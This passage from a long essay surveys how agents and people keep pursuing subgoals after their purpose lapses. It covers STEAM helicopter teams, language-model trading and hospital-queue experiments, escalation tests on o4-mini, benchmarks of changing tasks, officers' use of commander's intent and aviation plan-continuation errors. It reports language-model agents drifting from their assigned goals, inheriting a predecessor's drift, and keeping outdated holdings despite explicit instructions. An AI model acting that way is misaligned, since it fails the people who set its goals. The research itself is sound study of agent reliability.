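Here *τ* is the probability that some teammates do not already know, *C*ₘₜ is the harm if the team stops in an uncoordinated way, and *C*_c is the cost of sending the message. In good visibility, pilots do not announce reaching a point on the route, since everyone can see it and a misunderstanding would do little harm. They do announce enemy tanks, because even a small chance that someone has missed them is dangerous. The pilots use rough values of low, medium and high.

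Often a pilot only suspects that an activity has lost its point. If *δ* is the probability that it has, and *C*ₙ is the harm done by a false alarm, the pilot should end the activity only if *δτC*ₘₜ > *C*_c + (1 − *δ*)*C*ₙ. Suppose *τ* is 0.5, the harm from poor coordination (*C*ₘₜ) is 10, the burden of sending a message (*C*_c) is 1 and *C*ₙ is 6. A pilot that is certain ends the activity and sends the message, because 5 is greater than 1. One that is 30 per cent sure does neither, because 1.5 is less than 5.2. STEAM lets this pilot warn its team of a threat to the activity without ending it. Under the original theory of joint goals, a member that only suspected a problem had to carry on, so the warning is a useful addition for any team that can still communicate.

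Tambe tested the rule with four helicopters under six sets of conditions, which differed in visibility, the penalty for sending messages and who could hear a radio channel, among other things. A "balanced" team used the rule, a "cautious" team always communicated, and a "reckless" team sent a message only when the potential harm from silence was high. The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission under all six conditions, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six helicopters, the cautious team's simulation could no longer run in real time on the single computer Tambe allowed each team.

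Under normal conditions, the reckless team got stuck on the way to the attack position. When all its members could hear orders meant for the commander, it reached the position but got stuck there. In a separate simulation of transport helicopters with armed escorts, a reckless team managed with only one or two messages while events followed the plan. When Tambe made the transports late to meet their escorts, the balanced team coped but the reckless team did not. Communicating little can therefore work as long as events follow the plan, which is also when a team least needs to be told that a goal no longer applies.

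STEAM pilots took part in about ten large exercises, and the experienced human pilots who set their missions judged them favourably. The transports reused all 283 STEAM rules from the attack helicopters unchanged, while a simulated football team used 110. Tambe reports that almost all the earlier failures disappeared in benchmark runs, but gives no failure rates for the helicopters before and after the change.

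Pynadath and Tambe later examined the communication rule mathematically in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2002). In their example, a transport helicopter flies low and at half speed to avoid an enemy radar while an armed escort goes ahead. If the escort destroys the radar and the transport does not find out, the transport keeps flying low and at half speed, so the rest of the route takes about twice as long as necessary.

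Pynadath and Tambe varied the penalty for sending a message and the transport's chance of seeing the radar destroyed, each in steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1. Always reporting did worst when the penalty was high and the transport would probably see for itself. Never reporting did worst in the opposite conditions. They call STEAM's inequality a "crude approximation" of the best decision at that moment. Finding the best decision requires considering every way the mission could have gone so far and could go on from there, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the mission. A pilot that has to decide quickly may therefore do better with the approximation.

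### Two links in a chain

Dynamic Hierarchical Justification and STEAM address different reasons an agent might continue a subtask that no longer serves a purpose. Wray and Laird's Dynamic Hierarchical Justification works inside one agent and links a fact in its memory to the subtasks that depend on it. Tambe's STEAM passes the fact from one agent to another. If a wing aircraft sees an enemy flee and the lead does not, a message can correct the lead's information, and the record of dependencies can then remove the lead's outdated count of enemy aircraft. The lead would have no reason to count again without the message, and it might keep the old count even after receiving the message if it had no record of dependencies.

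Both methods still depend on what the designers wrote down. Soar records only the facts that the agent's rules used, and STEAM checks only the conditions a programmer has attached to each activity. When military experts decided that the helicopters should avoid enemy vehicles instead of flying over them, someone had to add such vehicles to the conditions for ending a flight plan, and STEAM then handled the communication with the team.

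If communication were jammed, the bridge robots would still have the record of dependencies but would not receive the messages. STEAM can also infer a lost role from observation, for instance when pilots see a teammate's helicopter destroyed, but the robots cannot see what happens to the convoy. Tambe mostly assumed in testing that messages would arrive, and left unreliable communication for later work.

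## Experiments with language-model agents

In a *language-model agent*, a model that continues text reads its instructions, incoming messages and a record of its earlier actions, and then writes its next action, such as a web search or a purchase. Everything it reads is its *context*. Unlike the simulated pilots, the agent has no stored list of facts in which a programmer could find an outdated item. The purpose of the task may take up one sentence at the top of the context, while the record of work on subgoals runs to many pages below it.

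Experimenters judge whether an agent has drifted from its goal mainly by its behaviour. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), goal drift is hard to detect as it happens because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible.

### A fund with two goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift by making agents choose between two goals while each managed a portfolio at a simulated investment company. Each step represented a quarter of a year, in which the agent received a budget, news and a list of stocks with growth forecasts. It had tools to look up emissions and to buy and sell stocks. Its instructions gave it one main goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. High-emission companies grew much faster than the others, so no purchase could serve both profit and low emissions.

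Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per condition. They compared each run with a baseline run in which the same model had the same goal and no pressure to depart from it. If the baseline agent put 80 per cent of its available money into stocks that fitted the goal and the tested agent put in 60 per cent, the drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

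In one condition, the agent received news stories and emails arguing for the other goal over 30 quarters. For instance, a pension fund might complain that environmental investing was hurting its retirees. The messages included no instruction to change goals, but all four models drifted. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents assigned to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for those assigned to make money. Adding a few sentences instructing the agent to pursue its own goal and ignore the other one significantly reduced drift for every model.

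### Profit first, emissions later

Another condition more closely resembles the bridge example, because it gave the agent a subgoal, a reason for it and a stopping point. The main goal was to minimize emissions, but the agent first had to maximize profit until the company managed $5 billion. The instructions explained that a company of that size could take part in large environmental investments. Once the company passed the threshold, the agent had to buy low-emission stocks and sell its high-emission ones. Nobody told the agent when the company had passed it, so the agent had to look up how much the company managed.

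The researchers made the company reach the threshold after 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 quarters, whatever the agent did, and then scored the next ten quarters. When scoring began, the agent had more than 95 per cent of its portfolio in stocks it had bought for profit. It could err by buying more of them, which raised the *action* score described above, or by failing to sell those it already held. The *inaction* score was the share of the final portfolio still in those stocks, minus the baseline agent's share.

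Suppose the baseline agent puts 80 per cent of its money into low-emission stocks and ends with 5 per cent of its portfolio in high-emission ones. The tested agent's figures are 75 and 45 per cent. Its action score is 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05, and its inaction score is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. Someone who watched only its purchases would think it had returned to its main goal.

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of 0 in all 240 of its runs, including the half with hostile emails after the switch. It drifted only slightly, through inaction, in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without the emails. Claude 3.5 Haiku, also without emails, bought almost entirely the right stocks but kept more of the old ones after longer profit phases. Inaction scores were consistently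 higher than action scores.

When the researchers asked the agents at the end what goal they were following, the answers largely matched the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always named its main goal. In the runs with emails, GPT-4o mini usually named profit or a mixture of profit and its main goal, which looks as if a subgoal had displaced the purpose. However, each model's 20 runs continued from the same profit phase, so an oddity in that history could have affected all of them.

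### What made the agents drift

The length of the text after the main goal explains little of the drift by itself. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one meaningless piece of text. The models drifted much less than they had after a real profit phase, except on Haiku's inaction score. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a similar result from a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered, but the collapses had no clear connection with how full the model's context was.

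In a second test, Arike and colleagues examined whether imitation contributes to drift. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, and a long profit phase contains many examples of the agent buying for profit. The researchers kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Later drift scores were higher when the context contained more of these random replies. Models that had drifted most in the original experiment also tended to do worst in this test, though most of these correlations were not statistically significant. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

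If imitation causes the drift, an agent that succeeds at a subgoal will find it harder to abandon, because every well-executed step adds an example to follow. Robots run by a language model would have had six hours of examples of holding the bridge by the time the convoy turned away.

In a third test, each agent continued from the other's history. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profit phase than from its own. Sonnet's action scores rose above zero for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's profit phase. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant, but later experiments tested the idea further.

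### Taking over from a weaker agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in the same simulation, with ten runs per experiment. The newer models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-4o mini was included for comparison. They ran the Gemini and Claude models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

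Their drift score describes the portfolio at a given moment:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*)/*B*

Here *A* is the money in stocks that fit the main goal, *M* is the money in stocks that don't, and *B* is the total budget. With 70 per cent in the right stocks and 30 per cent in the wrong ones, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. Drift can return to zero if the agent later sells the wrong stocks.

When the main goal was profit and messages argued for lower emissions for 30 quarters, every newer model showed no drift or almost none, while GPT-4o mini drifted again. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters, and had them continue it for ten more. Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking continued the drift and generally made it worse. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the correct goal but struggled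 to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

In the goal-switching task, agents had to minimize emissions and then pursue profit. GPT-4o mini completed a 32-quarter emissions phase and the next ten quarters before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters, though the thinking version of Gemini also did so after a 16-quarter emissions phase.

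Most of the models that failed had identified their task correctly. They put each new budget into profitable stocks but didn't sell the old low-emission ones. Qwen3 did the same in a run with no handover. It wrote that profit was now its only objective and named two holdings as prime candidates for sale. It then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell, although its instructions were to move all its money, including earlier investments, into suitable stocks.

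The agent failed to apply the change of goal to commitments it had already made. This is not displacement, because the agent could name its purpose and acted on it with new money. It did not follow Van Zee and colleagues' rule that dropping one intention should also remove those that depend on it.

Some of the apparent drift may have been confusion about the instructions. When Menon and colleagues removed the sentence about reinvesting old holdings, GPT-5-mini no longer returned fully to its goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Removing the sentence affected the other models less.

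The researchers also tested whether agents would notice a new goal after working toward a different one. An agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers changed the goal in its original instructions to low emissions without announcing it. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing profit. With thinking, Claude usually switched, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing the opposite of its task and needed to sell its high-emission stocks immediately.

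A model's tendency to put its original instructions ahead of later messages is a poor predictor of whether it will inherit drift. When a message directly contradicted the main goal, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always kept to that goal, and Qwen3 was the next most likely to do so. Yet Qwen3 was among the models that inherited drift most readily.

### The emergency room

Menon and colleagues repeated the experiments in a simulated hospital, with five runs each. The agent ordered a queue of patients, and its main goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition. Messages about deaths and bad publicity pushed it to treat the most seriously ill first. The researchers measured drift by dividing the number of patient pairs in the wrong order by the number that could have been in the wrong order.

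Inherited drift was much weaker in the queue-sorting task than in the trading task. After taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, only Qwen3 showed notable drift. After a goal switch, only Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less likely to cause confusion than managing a portfolio. The switch may also have been easier to detect, because the instructions gave the hour when priorities would change and the agent saw the current time at every step, whereas the trading agent had to look up whether it had reached its target.

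The hospital test also shows a limit of drift scores. An agent that moved a dying uninsured patient to the front of the queue would score worse than one that left the patient waiting, because the score measures how closely an agent follows its stated goal, even when that goal no longer serves a worthwhile purpose.

### Why handovers matter

A large task may pass through several agents. A cheap model might do the routine work until a stronger one takes over, or a new machine might replace a damaged one. The successor needs the record of earlier work to know what has happened, but that record also contains its predecessor's choices, and some models treat those choices as precedents.

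In the bridge example, the brigade might relieve the first group of robots with a second group that has better software. The better software may not help if the new group starts by reading six hours of messages about defending the bridge. Testing the new robots on their own would not reveal this problem, since most of the newer trading agents resisted drift until they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Tests of a system that will receive handovers therefore have to include handovers from agents that have drifted.

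### Staying with a failing investment

People often put more into a failing course of action because they have already invested in it, a pattern known as *escalation of commitment*. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) looked for this pattern in a single model, OpenAI's o4-mini, over 6,500 trials.

In the basic version, o4-mini acted as a company's financial executive. It invested $10 million in one of two divisions, saw how that division did over five years, and then divided another $20 million between the two. It gave the division it had first chosen an average of $4.65 million if the division had done badly and $14.41 million if it had done well. When a predecessor had made the bad choice, the model gave the failing division slightly more, $5.18 million. Being responsible for the first decision therefore slightly reduced how much o4-mini put into a failing division,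 whereas it increased how much people did in the original version of this experiment. When the model acted as an adviser, it did not endorse a plan to put more money into a failing division in any of 500 trials.

The model behaved differently when two copies of it discussed the second investment over three rounds of messages. The pairs escalated in 46.2 per cent of 249 trials when one copy made the decision and the other advised, and in 99.2 per cent of 251 trials when they decided as equals.

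That contrast would matter for teams of machines, but the published figures don't fit together. The paper gives the average share of money going to one division as 46.2 per cent for the first set of pairs, 99.2 per cent for the second and 48.7 per cent overall. The groups were nearly equal in size, so the overall average should be about 73 per cent. The discussion section also describes the behaviour in these trials as rational in one place and as near-universal escalation in another. Another team would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on it.

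In the last study, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over two decades. The executive owned stock options tied to that division, was going through a divorce and had a child's university fees to pay. On average, the model gave the division 68.95 per cent of a $50 million budget, and the share was at least 60 per cent in more than 97 per cent of 2,000 trials.

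This shows that a prompt can produce persistence, but it's a weak test of whether a model becomes attached to its own past decisions, because the model made only one decision and the stock options gave its character a selfish reason to favour the division. A robot's orders wouldn't normally include anything comparable, though telling a machine that it is the proud defender of a position might be unwise for the same reason.

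### When the world changes mid-task

In the trading experiments, the agents' instructions specified in advance when their goal would change. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on changes they were not warned about. In one example, an agent has to send insulin to a clinic, but after the van leaves, the clinic announces that it will close early. The agent has to notice the new hours and arrange a faster delivery.

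The benchmark has 227 tasks of this kind, and its designers checked that each change defeated the original plan. Of these tasks, 197 could still be solved, and programs checked whether the agent had done so. The other 30 had no solution, and the agent succeeded only if it recognized this and told the user. Another language model judged those cases. The table gives success rates for some of the models, averaged over three runs.

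| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8% | 31.3% | 23.7% | 52.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 52.2% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.6% | 30.4% | 21.5% | 52.2% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36.6% | 27.9% | 15.8% | 63.3% | 32.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score of any model tested, though these figures date from early 2026 and stronger models have appeared since. Hui and colleagues also retested four models on the tasks with the changes removed. All four did better, and their ranking changed considerably, so success in a stable setting was a poor predictor of success in a changing one.

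The most relevant failure is what Hui and colleagues call *stale-state execution*, in which agents kept acting on outdated information, for example by repeatedly trying a route that had closed. They also misread the cause of a problem, treating a legal restriction as a technical fault, and stopped after one successful repair without checking that the whole task was done.

Models handled expired deadlines comparatively well but did badly when priorities changed or a route closed. This gives some support to putting an expiry date on an order like "hold the bridge".

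Hui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-3-4B, on examples in which the agent worked out why something had failed, checked the current situation and verified the result. Its overall score rose from 10.6 to 27.2 per cent, and its score on impossible tasks rose from 10 to 64.4 per cent, higher than any of the large models. Its success on solvable tasks also rose, so it was not simply giving up more often. However, its training tasks came from the same process as the test, so it may do less well with other kinds of change.

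### When the user changes the request

An agent has less to work out when someone tells it about a change directly. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted agents partway through 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. The interruption added a missing detail, corrected a mistaken one or withdrew an unnecessary one. It arrived after 60 per cent of the steps the agent had taken in an uninterrupted run, and the agent succeeded if its final result met the updated request. These success rates follow from the published counts:

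| Model | Detail added | Detail corrected | Detail withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |

Without the update, Claude Opus 4.5 met the final request in 2 per cent of the correction tasks and 13 per cent of the addition tasks, so it clearly used the new information when it had it. But the comparison did not include runs in which the agent had the full request from the start. A failure after an interruption could mean that the agent adapted badly or that it could not have done the task even with the full request from the start.

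In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. In the failed run, the agent could acknowledge the message and still leave the old starting point in the map's search form, so it reported times for the wrong journey. Like the trading agents that kept their old stocks, it had the right goal but relied on earlier work that was out of date.

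Of the three changes, withdrawing a detail is the most similar to a purpose lapsing. If a traveller no longer cares about a hotel's rating, filtering by rating becomes pointless. Even when Opus wasn't told about the withdrawal, it met the final request 30 per cent of the time, because an answer that satisfies an unnecessary condition can still be correct. Pursuing a pointless subgoal on a website often does little harm, so it is a poor model for fighting over a bridge.

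### Deciding which work is still good

After a change, an agent has to decide which of its earlier results it can still use. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, calls this *salvage* and lets the agent keep, patch or discard each result.

Chowdhury tested several policies on 1,080 simulated changes to travel plans. Continuing with the old plan was wrong every time. Keeping all the old results while planning for the new goal was right 67 per cent of the time, but failed in all 360 cases where the traveller's preferences had changed. Starting again was always right but wasteful. A program that traced which results the change affected was also always right, and its plans were 43 per cent cheaper than those made by starting again.

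The paper also proves that any fixed rule that looks only at a step's own requirement must sometimes keep a useless result or throw away a good one. Suppose an agent has searched for hotels, filtered them by location and then filtered them by rating, when the user asks to be near the airport instead. The required rating hasn't changed, so the rating step passes the check, but its result is useless because the filter was applied to hotels in the wrong place. If the rating filter had not depended on the location, the step would also have passed, and its result would have been worth keeping.

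The route planner at the bridge had this limitation because it could not have learned from the supply task alone that the convoy had gone. An agent needs to know what its current step depends on higher up in the plan.

In Chowdhury's tests, a language model did better when it had less to decide. When GPT-4o judged one result at a time in 188 artificial plans, it reused 30 outdated results and achieved 28 per cent of the possible savings. When GPT-4o identified only what kind of change had occurred and an ordinary program traced the consequences, the two together reused no outdated results and achieved all the savings. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well with this arrangement. The program needs an accurate record of which requirement each result depends on, much like the record that Soar keeps of the facts behind a subtask.

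Chowdhury also tested handovers in 120 runs with GPT-5 in STT-Arena's environments. Agents that kept their completed work and full message history passed 11 per cent of the time, no better than agents that started again. Agents that kept their completed work but replaced the history with a short account of what was done and what remained passed 52 per cent of the time. The old messages themselves may hold an agent back, though Chowdhury did not test the cause.

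For the relief robots at the bridge, this would mean receiving a summary of the state of the position, the ammunition count and the remaining task instead of six hours of messages. The summary would also have to include the reason for holding the bridge. *The Horizon Gap* warns that when an agent compresses its context to save space, information can disappear without any sign of the loss.

### From the trading desk to the bridge

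Of these experiments, the $5 billion task most closely resembles a lapsed military objective. The agent has a subgoal with a stated reason, can keep pursuing it successfully, and must notice for itself when to stop. Its task is otherwise much easier than that of the robots at the bridge. Its instructions specify exactly when to stop and what to do next, and it can look up an accurate figure at any time, which nobody jams or falsifies.

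The results are therefore more useful as warnings than as reassurance. If an agent keeps its old investments after reaching an explicit threshold, there is little reason to trust it with an objective whose purpose might lapse without notice. But GPT-5.1's good results don't show that it would leave the bridge at the right time, because it never had to infer that a subgoal had become pointless. In other ways, the trading agents may have been more prone to drift than a robot would be. They faced repeated messages arguing for the wrong goal, which a robot might not, and a robot controlled by hand-written rules would not imitate its own history as these models seem to.

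Cohen and Levesque allow an agent to drop a goal that has been achieved, is impossible or is no longer relevant. The $5 billion threshold tests the first case, and STT-Arena's impossible tasks test the second. The withdrawn details test the third only weakly, because the user announces the change. When the world changes without an announcement, as in STT-Arena, the change also breaks the plan, so the agent meets an obstacle. The robots at the bridge meet no obstacle that would reveal that the convoy has gone.

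*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) studies web agents that divide a task into subgoals and check after each one whether they have completed it. They move on if they have, and replan if they repeatedly fail. This check helps with failed subgoals, but it doesn't test whether a subgoal serves the task, so an agent that completed a pointless subgoal would still move on to the next.

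These experiments also provide little evidence about agents that give up too early. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) reports that an agent abandoned its plan at essentially every step once the researcher removed the program that stored the plan. But that agent never saw the plan it was supposed to follow, and no agent in the study completed a level of its game.

A better test would need only a small change to the trading simulation. The agent seeks profit because a company with $5 billion can join certain environmental investments. When the agent is halfway to that threshold, a news item could report that those investments have closed to new members. The agent could still reach $5 billion, but doing so would no longer serve its main goal, so it should start pursuing low emissions early or ask the management. In matched runs, the news would concern unrelated investments,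 and the agent should keep seeking profit. Comparing the two sets of runs would show whether the agent had connected the subgoal with the reason for it, and how often it dropped a subgoal that was still useful.

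## Experiments with officers and pilots

US Army orders state the purpose of each task so that officers can adapt when the plan fails. Lawrence Shattuck of the US Military Academy tested how well this works by giving officers news of events that their orders did not cover. The study is small, but it has an advantage over the tests of language models because the person who wrote each order also judged the responses to it.

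### Four battalions

*Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes the experiment, in which four battalion commanders each received a brigade order and worked with their staffs to turn it into a battalion order that included a statement of intent. Each battalion commander then gave this order to four company commanders, who wrote their own orders and briefed them back.

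An investigator read all the orders and then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the company could not complete its task but could still serve the battalion commander's purpose. In the other, the company had completed its task more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck and Woods considered the intent statements informative enough to guide the company commanders in both cases.

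Each battalion commander first described how the company commanders should respond to a set of reports. The company commanders then received the same reports and reasoned aloud on video about what they would do. The battalion commanders watched the recordings and decided whether each response matched their intent.

The 16 company commanders gave 32 responses, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of them, or 53 per cent. Shattuck and Woods then discounted six of the 17. In three, the company commander had misread the situation and so stayed in place, which happened to be what the battalion commander wanted. In the other three, the two commanders' decisions differed substantially, but the battalion commander had accepted the response because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34 per cent of the 32 responses.

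Discounting the coincidences makes sense, since an officer who is right by mistake may well be wrong next time. Discounting the other three is more debatable. A statement of intent is supposed to allow different ways of reaching the same result, and the commander who wrote it may be the best judge of whether an unexpected action would achieve that result. Removing only the coincidences leaves 14 matches, or 44 per cent.

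### What the officers did with the purpose

The officers whose responses matched began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred specifically to the battalion's procedures and statement of intent, and they recognized that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting.

The unsuccessful officers generally did not mention the intent. Some made tactical errors, such as ordering a move they had no time to complete, and some overlooked information they had just received about the enemy. A few refused to act until they knew more. Others followed their procedures rigidly and would not leave their assigned task even when a major event on a neighbouring part of the battlefield endangered the higher goal.

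These last officers came closer to subgoal drift than anyone else in the study. They had the purpose in writing and had received the news, whereas jamming prevents the robots at the bridge from receiving theirs. Shattuck and Woods don't say how many officers behaved this way. They also don't give separate results for the two kinds of report, so we can't tell whether a blocked task or an early success caused more trouble.

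The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months. Holder notes that the length of time they had worked together had no significant effect on the results, although with 16 officers only a large effect would have been easy to detect. Some pairs disagreed about the meaning of basic terms such as "delay", so an officer could follow an order faithfully and still do something the commander had not intended.

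The way the battalion commanders wrote their intent may also have contributed. Many described in detail how the operation should unfold, which Shattuck and Woods compare to marking a single path through a problem. If something unexpected blocks that path, the description doesn't help anyone find another. Shattuck and Woods recommend describing the range of acceptable solutions instead.

*A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner, Freeman and colleagues, 2007) describes a test of a similar idea using a simulated law-enforcement task. Some statements of intent named the leader's preferred actions, while others listed priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost. According to Holder, people who received the priorities understood the leader's intent better and adapted better. For the bridge robots, "protect the convoy first and the position second" would probably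 be more useful than detailed instructions for defending the position.

Shattuck's results are suggestive, but they cannot establish how often officers misapply intent in war. Even if all 32 responses were independent, 11 matches would be consistent with a true match rate between about 20 and 52 per cent. The responses were not independent, since each officer answered twice and four officers shared each order. The officers also answered in a classroom-like exercise, with no enemy, staff or radio.

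The experiment had no control group, so it does not show how much the statements of intent helped. Officers without a statement might have matched their commander even less often. The successful officers tended to mention the intent, but this does not show that consulting it led to their success, because better officers may both consult the intent and make better decisions for other reasons.

Earlier work by Woods and others suggests that the problem extends beyond armies. In a field study of technicians using a computer adviser, 78 per cent of the correct solutions departed from the planned procedure. In nuclear power plants, Woods and colleagues found that some operators kept following the rules after circumstances had changed, while others improvised without knowing enough to do it well, and the bridge robots could make either error.

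### Crews that press on

An airline crew approaching a storm faces a similar choice. Landing at the planned airport is a subgoal of getting the passengers there safely, and it can stop serving that purpose while still looking achievable. Aviation researchers use the term *plan continuation error* for a decision to continue with the original plan despite signs that conditions have changed.

Such errors are common in accident records. Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, examined decisions from a US government review of 37 airline accidents in which the crew's behaviour was a cause. The review found that tactical decision errors contributed to 25 of them. Orasanu, Fischer and Davison (2002), in *Risk Perception*, report that about three-quarters of these errors were plan continuation errors. They also cite an analysis in which 62 per cent of bad-weather accidents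 outside the major airlines involved such an error.

Benjamin Berman and Key Dismukes, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation in 2006, describe a NASA study that found the same tendency in at least 9 of 19 airline accidents. One of their examples is American Airlines Flight 1420, which crashed at Little Rock, Arkansas, in June 1999. As the aircraft approached, controllers reported shifting winds, gusts, heavy rain and low visibility. The crew accepted a different runway to suit the wind, tried a close-in visual approach to save time, and changed to an instrument approach as conditions worsened. They landed in the storm, the aircraft ran off the runway, and 11 people died.

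The crew replanned throughout, but they changed only how they would land, not whether they should. Their skill at this local replanning may have kept the approach going. News of the storm reached them in fragments, and for several minutes the aircraft's weather radar was pointing away from it. Berman and Dismukes think almost any experienced crew with the same information could have made similar errors, and they do not attribute the accident to carelessness.

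The crew of Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 had clearer warnings when they approached Burbank, California, in March 2000. Company procedures called for a stable approach by 1,000 feet above the runway, but the aircraft was then more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the desired rate. An automatic system repeatedly warned the crew to pull up. The first officer saw that the approach was outside the limits but said nothing because the captain was already doing everything possible to correct it. The aircraft overran the runway, broke through a fence and crossed a street, seriously injuring two passengers.

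Berman and Dismukes argue that trying to rescue a bad landing approach takes up the attention that pilots need to judge whether they can rescue it. An overloaded crew reacts to one event after another and stops asking whether the plan will work. The bridge robots' software could have a similar problem if it put urgent repairs first and checked the purpose only when it had spare computing time, which it might never have under heavy fire.

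Accident records exclude the crews who continued and landed safely. Orasanu and Martin acknowledge that nobody knows how many such crews there were, so the records can't be used to estimate how often pilots continue or how dangerous it usually is. The safe landings may also make the problem worse. Berman and Dismukes suggest that each successful deviation from procedure leads pilots to judge the next one as less risky.

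### Pilots in simulators

In a simulator, researchers can count every pilot who continues into bad weather, whatever the outcome. *Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making in continued flight into deteriorating weather conditions* (2024) reports an experiment in which 36 licensed pilots each made two simulated flights under visual flight rules, which require pilots to keep clear of cloud and have adequate visibility. The pilots broke these rules in 42 per cent of the flights. In one of the two scenarios, a flight along a coast, pilots who had already flown further were more likely to continue into bad weather. Those who continued tolerated more risk and tended to be more active and better qualified than the others.

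Wiegmann and Goh (2000), in *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather*, studied why some pilots continue into bad weather and others don't. They gave 32 pilots from a university training programme a simulated flight of about an hour. After 45 minutes, visibility fell from 5 miles to 2 and the cloud base dropped from 5,000 feet to 1,500, below the minimum for visual flight. A pilot who had not chosen to divert within five minutes counted as continuing.

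The best predictors of a pilot's choice were how accurately they estimated the visibility, how highly they rated their own skill and judgement, and how often they took risks. A pilot who overestimates the visibility may be willing to abandon the plan but not realize that they should. In the formal theory's terms, this pilot still believes that the condition for continuing holds. A better weather display might help this pilot, but one who sees the weather accurately and continues anyway needs a different remedy.

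### Effort already spent

The effect of distance flown resembles escalation of commitment, which Barkett and colleagues looked for in o4-mini. Their investment task came from a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, in which business students put the most money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The usual explanation is self-justification, the desire to show that one's first decision was right.

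Self-justification does not explain Shattuck's results well, because the company commanders had not chosen their tasks. They may have become attached to the orders they wrote for carrying out those tasks, but an officer can also stick to a task out of obedience or uncertainty.

The evidence from pilots is mixed too. A pilot who has flown further often has less left to fly, which can be a good reason to continue, although the distance already flown is not in itself a reason. Orasanu and colleagues cite a finding with the same problem: pilots are more likely to fly through a thunderstorm, instead of around it, when they are close to the airport. To isolate the effect of past effort, an experimenter has to keep the remaining distance the same.

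In one simulator experiment, pilots with a financial incentive flew on for longer than pilots without one when they met bad weather early in the flight. This result fits better with the view that pilots are slow to revise their impression of the weather than with the view that they fly on mainly because of past effort, which should have its strongest effect late in a flight.

Wiegmann and Goh describe an experiment by O'Hare and Smitheram in which pilots were less likely to continue their flight when the researchers encouraged them to see diverting as a gain in safety and continuing as a possible loss. The effect did not appear when pilots framed the choice themselves.

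Employers can draw pilots' attention away from safety by rewarding punctuality. When Orasanu and colleagues surveyed pilots at a large US airline about the risks in their work, 79 per cent of the answers concerned safety. But the pilots said that risks to schedules, costs and careers affected their decisions more often than physical danger did. So although they knew that safety mattered most, much of their daily practice was in protecting other goals.

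### When people want a robot to ask

The officers and pilots had to notice for themselves that a plan no longer fitted. A robot that is still in contact could instead alert the person who gave the order. In *When does a human replan?* (2018), Shaikh and Goodrich proposed several occasions for such an alert but did not test them on users. They tested three of them in a follow-up, *Intent-based Robotic Path-Replanning* (2019).

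In their system, a person specifies how much weight the robot should give to speed, stealth and safety. The robot scores its route on each and measures how closely the balance of scores matches the person's preferences by taking the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. A perfect match is 1. Suppose someone values stealth three times as much as speed, and the route scores 0.9 for stealth and 0.3 for speed. If an enemy moves closer and the stealth score falls to 0.3, the match falls from 1 to about 0.89. With a threshold of 0.95, the robot would stop and offer a new route.

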